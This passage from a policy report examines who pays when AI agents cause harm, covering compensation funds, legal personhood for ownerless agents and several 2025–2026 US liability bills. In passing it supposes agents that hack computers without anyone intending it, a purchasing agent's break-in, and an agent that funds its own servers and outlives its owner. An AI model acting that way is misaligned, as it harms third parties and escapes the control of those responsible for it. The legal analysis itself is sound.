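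Another weakness is that the fund could run short if a theft happened early. Ten developers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion theft, would cause $200 million of expected harm a year, so each might pay $20 million a year into the fund. If the first theft happened after a year, the fund would hold $200 million and need $1 billion. The state would have to lend it the rest, as states already back the insurance for nuclear plants.

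### Making the system itself liable

The European experts rejected legal personhood for AI systems in 2019. They argued that even harm from fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that people or companies took, and that giving them new duties would be better than creating a new kind of legal person. A liable system could also pay only from assets someone had given it. If a company gave an agent $1 million and made it a legal person, and the agent caused $50 million of damage, the company would be shielded from the other $49 million of claims.

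Leibo and colleagues defend personhood for AI systems that may have nobody behind them, such as an agent that pays for its own servers and outlives its owner. They compare such an agent to a ship. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant bring a case against the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

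They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to penalties without having the right to vote. The agent would also need an address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that victims and courts could find it.

Alexander and colleagues understand ship cases differently. In their view, the court gains authority over the ship as it did over the casks of wine, without recognising it as a person, and its judgment binds everyone with an interest in the property, including people who are absent or unknown. Victims of an ownerless agent could therefore be paid from its money without the law treating the agent as a person. Alexander and colleagues do not reject personhood altogether, since they think treating some future AI systems as objects could produce increasingly strained legal decisions.

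The comparison with ships has practical limits too. A ship is usually valuable, so its owner has good reason to pay for its release. An ownerless agent may have only $40,000 in its account after causing $2 million of damage. The victims would then receive 2% of their loss, whether or not the law treats the agent as a person. Arresting a ship also stops it from trading in another port, but seizing an agent may leave other copies running.

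Legal personhood would be useful for an agent that had money and did business openly, because it could sign contracts and buy insurance in its own name. Personhood would be dangerous if it replaced the liability of developers and operators, but less dangerous if victims could sue them as well as the agent. Idaho and Utah have instead passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would bar a model from owning property, making contracts or being a party to a lawsuit.

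### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration has supported holding AI developers financially responsible but prefers to do so under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But few court decisions have settled who pays for the acts of an agent that nobody told to do harm, or how careful its developer has to be.

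The draft SAFE AI Act would settle part of this question by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text on 2 December 2026, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the bill's liability rules ambitious and consider the bill the strongest of three on frontier AI now before Congress.

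The liability rule fits the purchasing agent well, because nobody intended the break-in and the wholesaler was a stranger to everyone involved. How it applies to stolen weights depends on whose intention counts. Suppose a thief tells a stolen model to shut down a factory, which the developer never intended. The factory could claim from the developer if only the developer's intention mattered, but it would have a claim only against the thief if the rule excluded any harm a user intended. The rule would also help victims much more if developers could not avoid liability by proving that they had taken care.

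When the sponsors announced the bill's outline in November, they emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models more than liability (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties may deter developers, but they normally go to the government, so victims need a separate right to compensation.

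Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill is based on the federal law against hacking, which prosecutors have trouble applying when an agent breaks into a computer and no human meant it to. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

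Both kinds of liability in the bill depend on what the defendant knew. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. The restaurant owner would therefore owe the wholesaler nothing. If the developer had published the results of hacking tests, its knowledge would be easy to prove, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. If they were, the wholesaler would lose.

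The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI. According to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would let the federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a product, even for their own use. A company that retrained a downloaded model could therefore count as a developer.

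This bill directly addresses developers that cannot pay. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a deployer may be liable for misusing a product or modifying it without permission, but can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. This would give small deployers some protection as long as the victim could collect from the developer. The bill is a sensible compromise between channelling and joint liability, although the victim still has to prove a defect or another recognised ground for the claim.

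The table gives the position in early December 2026. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Main condition | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Developer | The model takes an unintended action against a third party | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operator and developer | Knowledge; for developers, also a lack of reasonable safeguards | Introduced in the Senate, autumn 2026 |
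| CLAIM Act | Developer | An agent harms a third party | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, sometimes deployer | A defect, missing warning or similar ground | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developer and deployer | Breach of a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI system to sue its developer (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The Trump America AI Act relies on a duty of care (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026), so it would probably not help a victim whose injury nobody could have foreseen. By contrast, the RISE Act of 2025 (text on congress.wiki) would give developers conditional immunity when a professional, such as a doctor, makes an error while using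 their product.

Bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. States could act sooner, but a federal law might override them. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules, such as the Future of Life Institute's model bills. A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would have overridden state AI laws while creating a federal duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If such a law displaced state rules on strict liability, some victims could have a weaker claim than before.

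In Europe, the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive has led to calls for a new law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, including during tests before its release. The revised Product Liability Directive is of little use when the harm occurs during such tests, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has not put on the market or into service.
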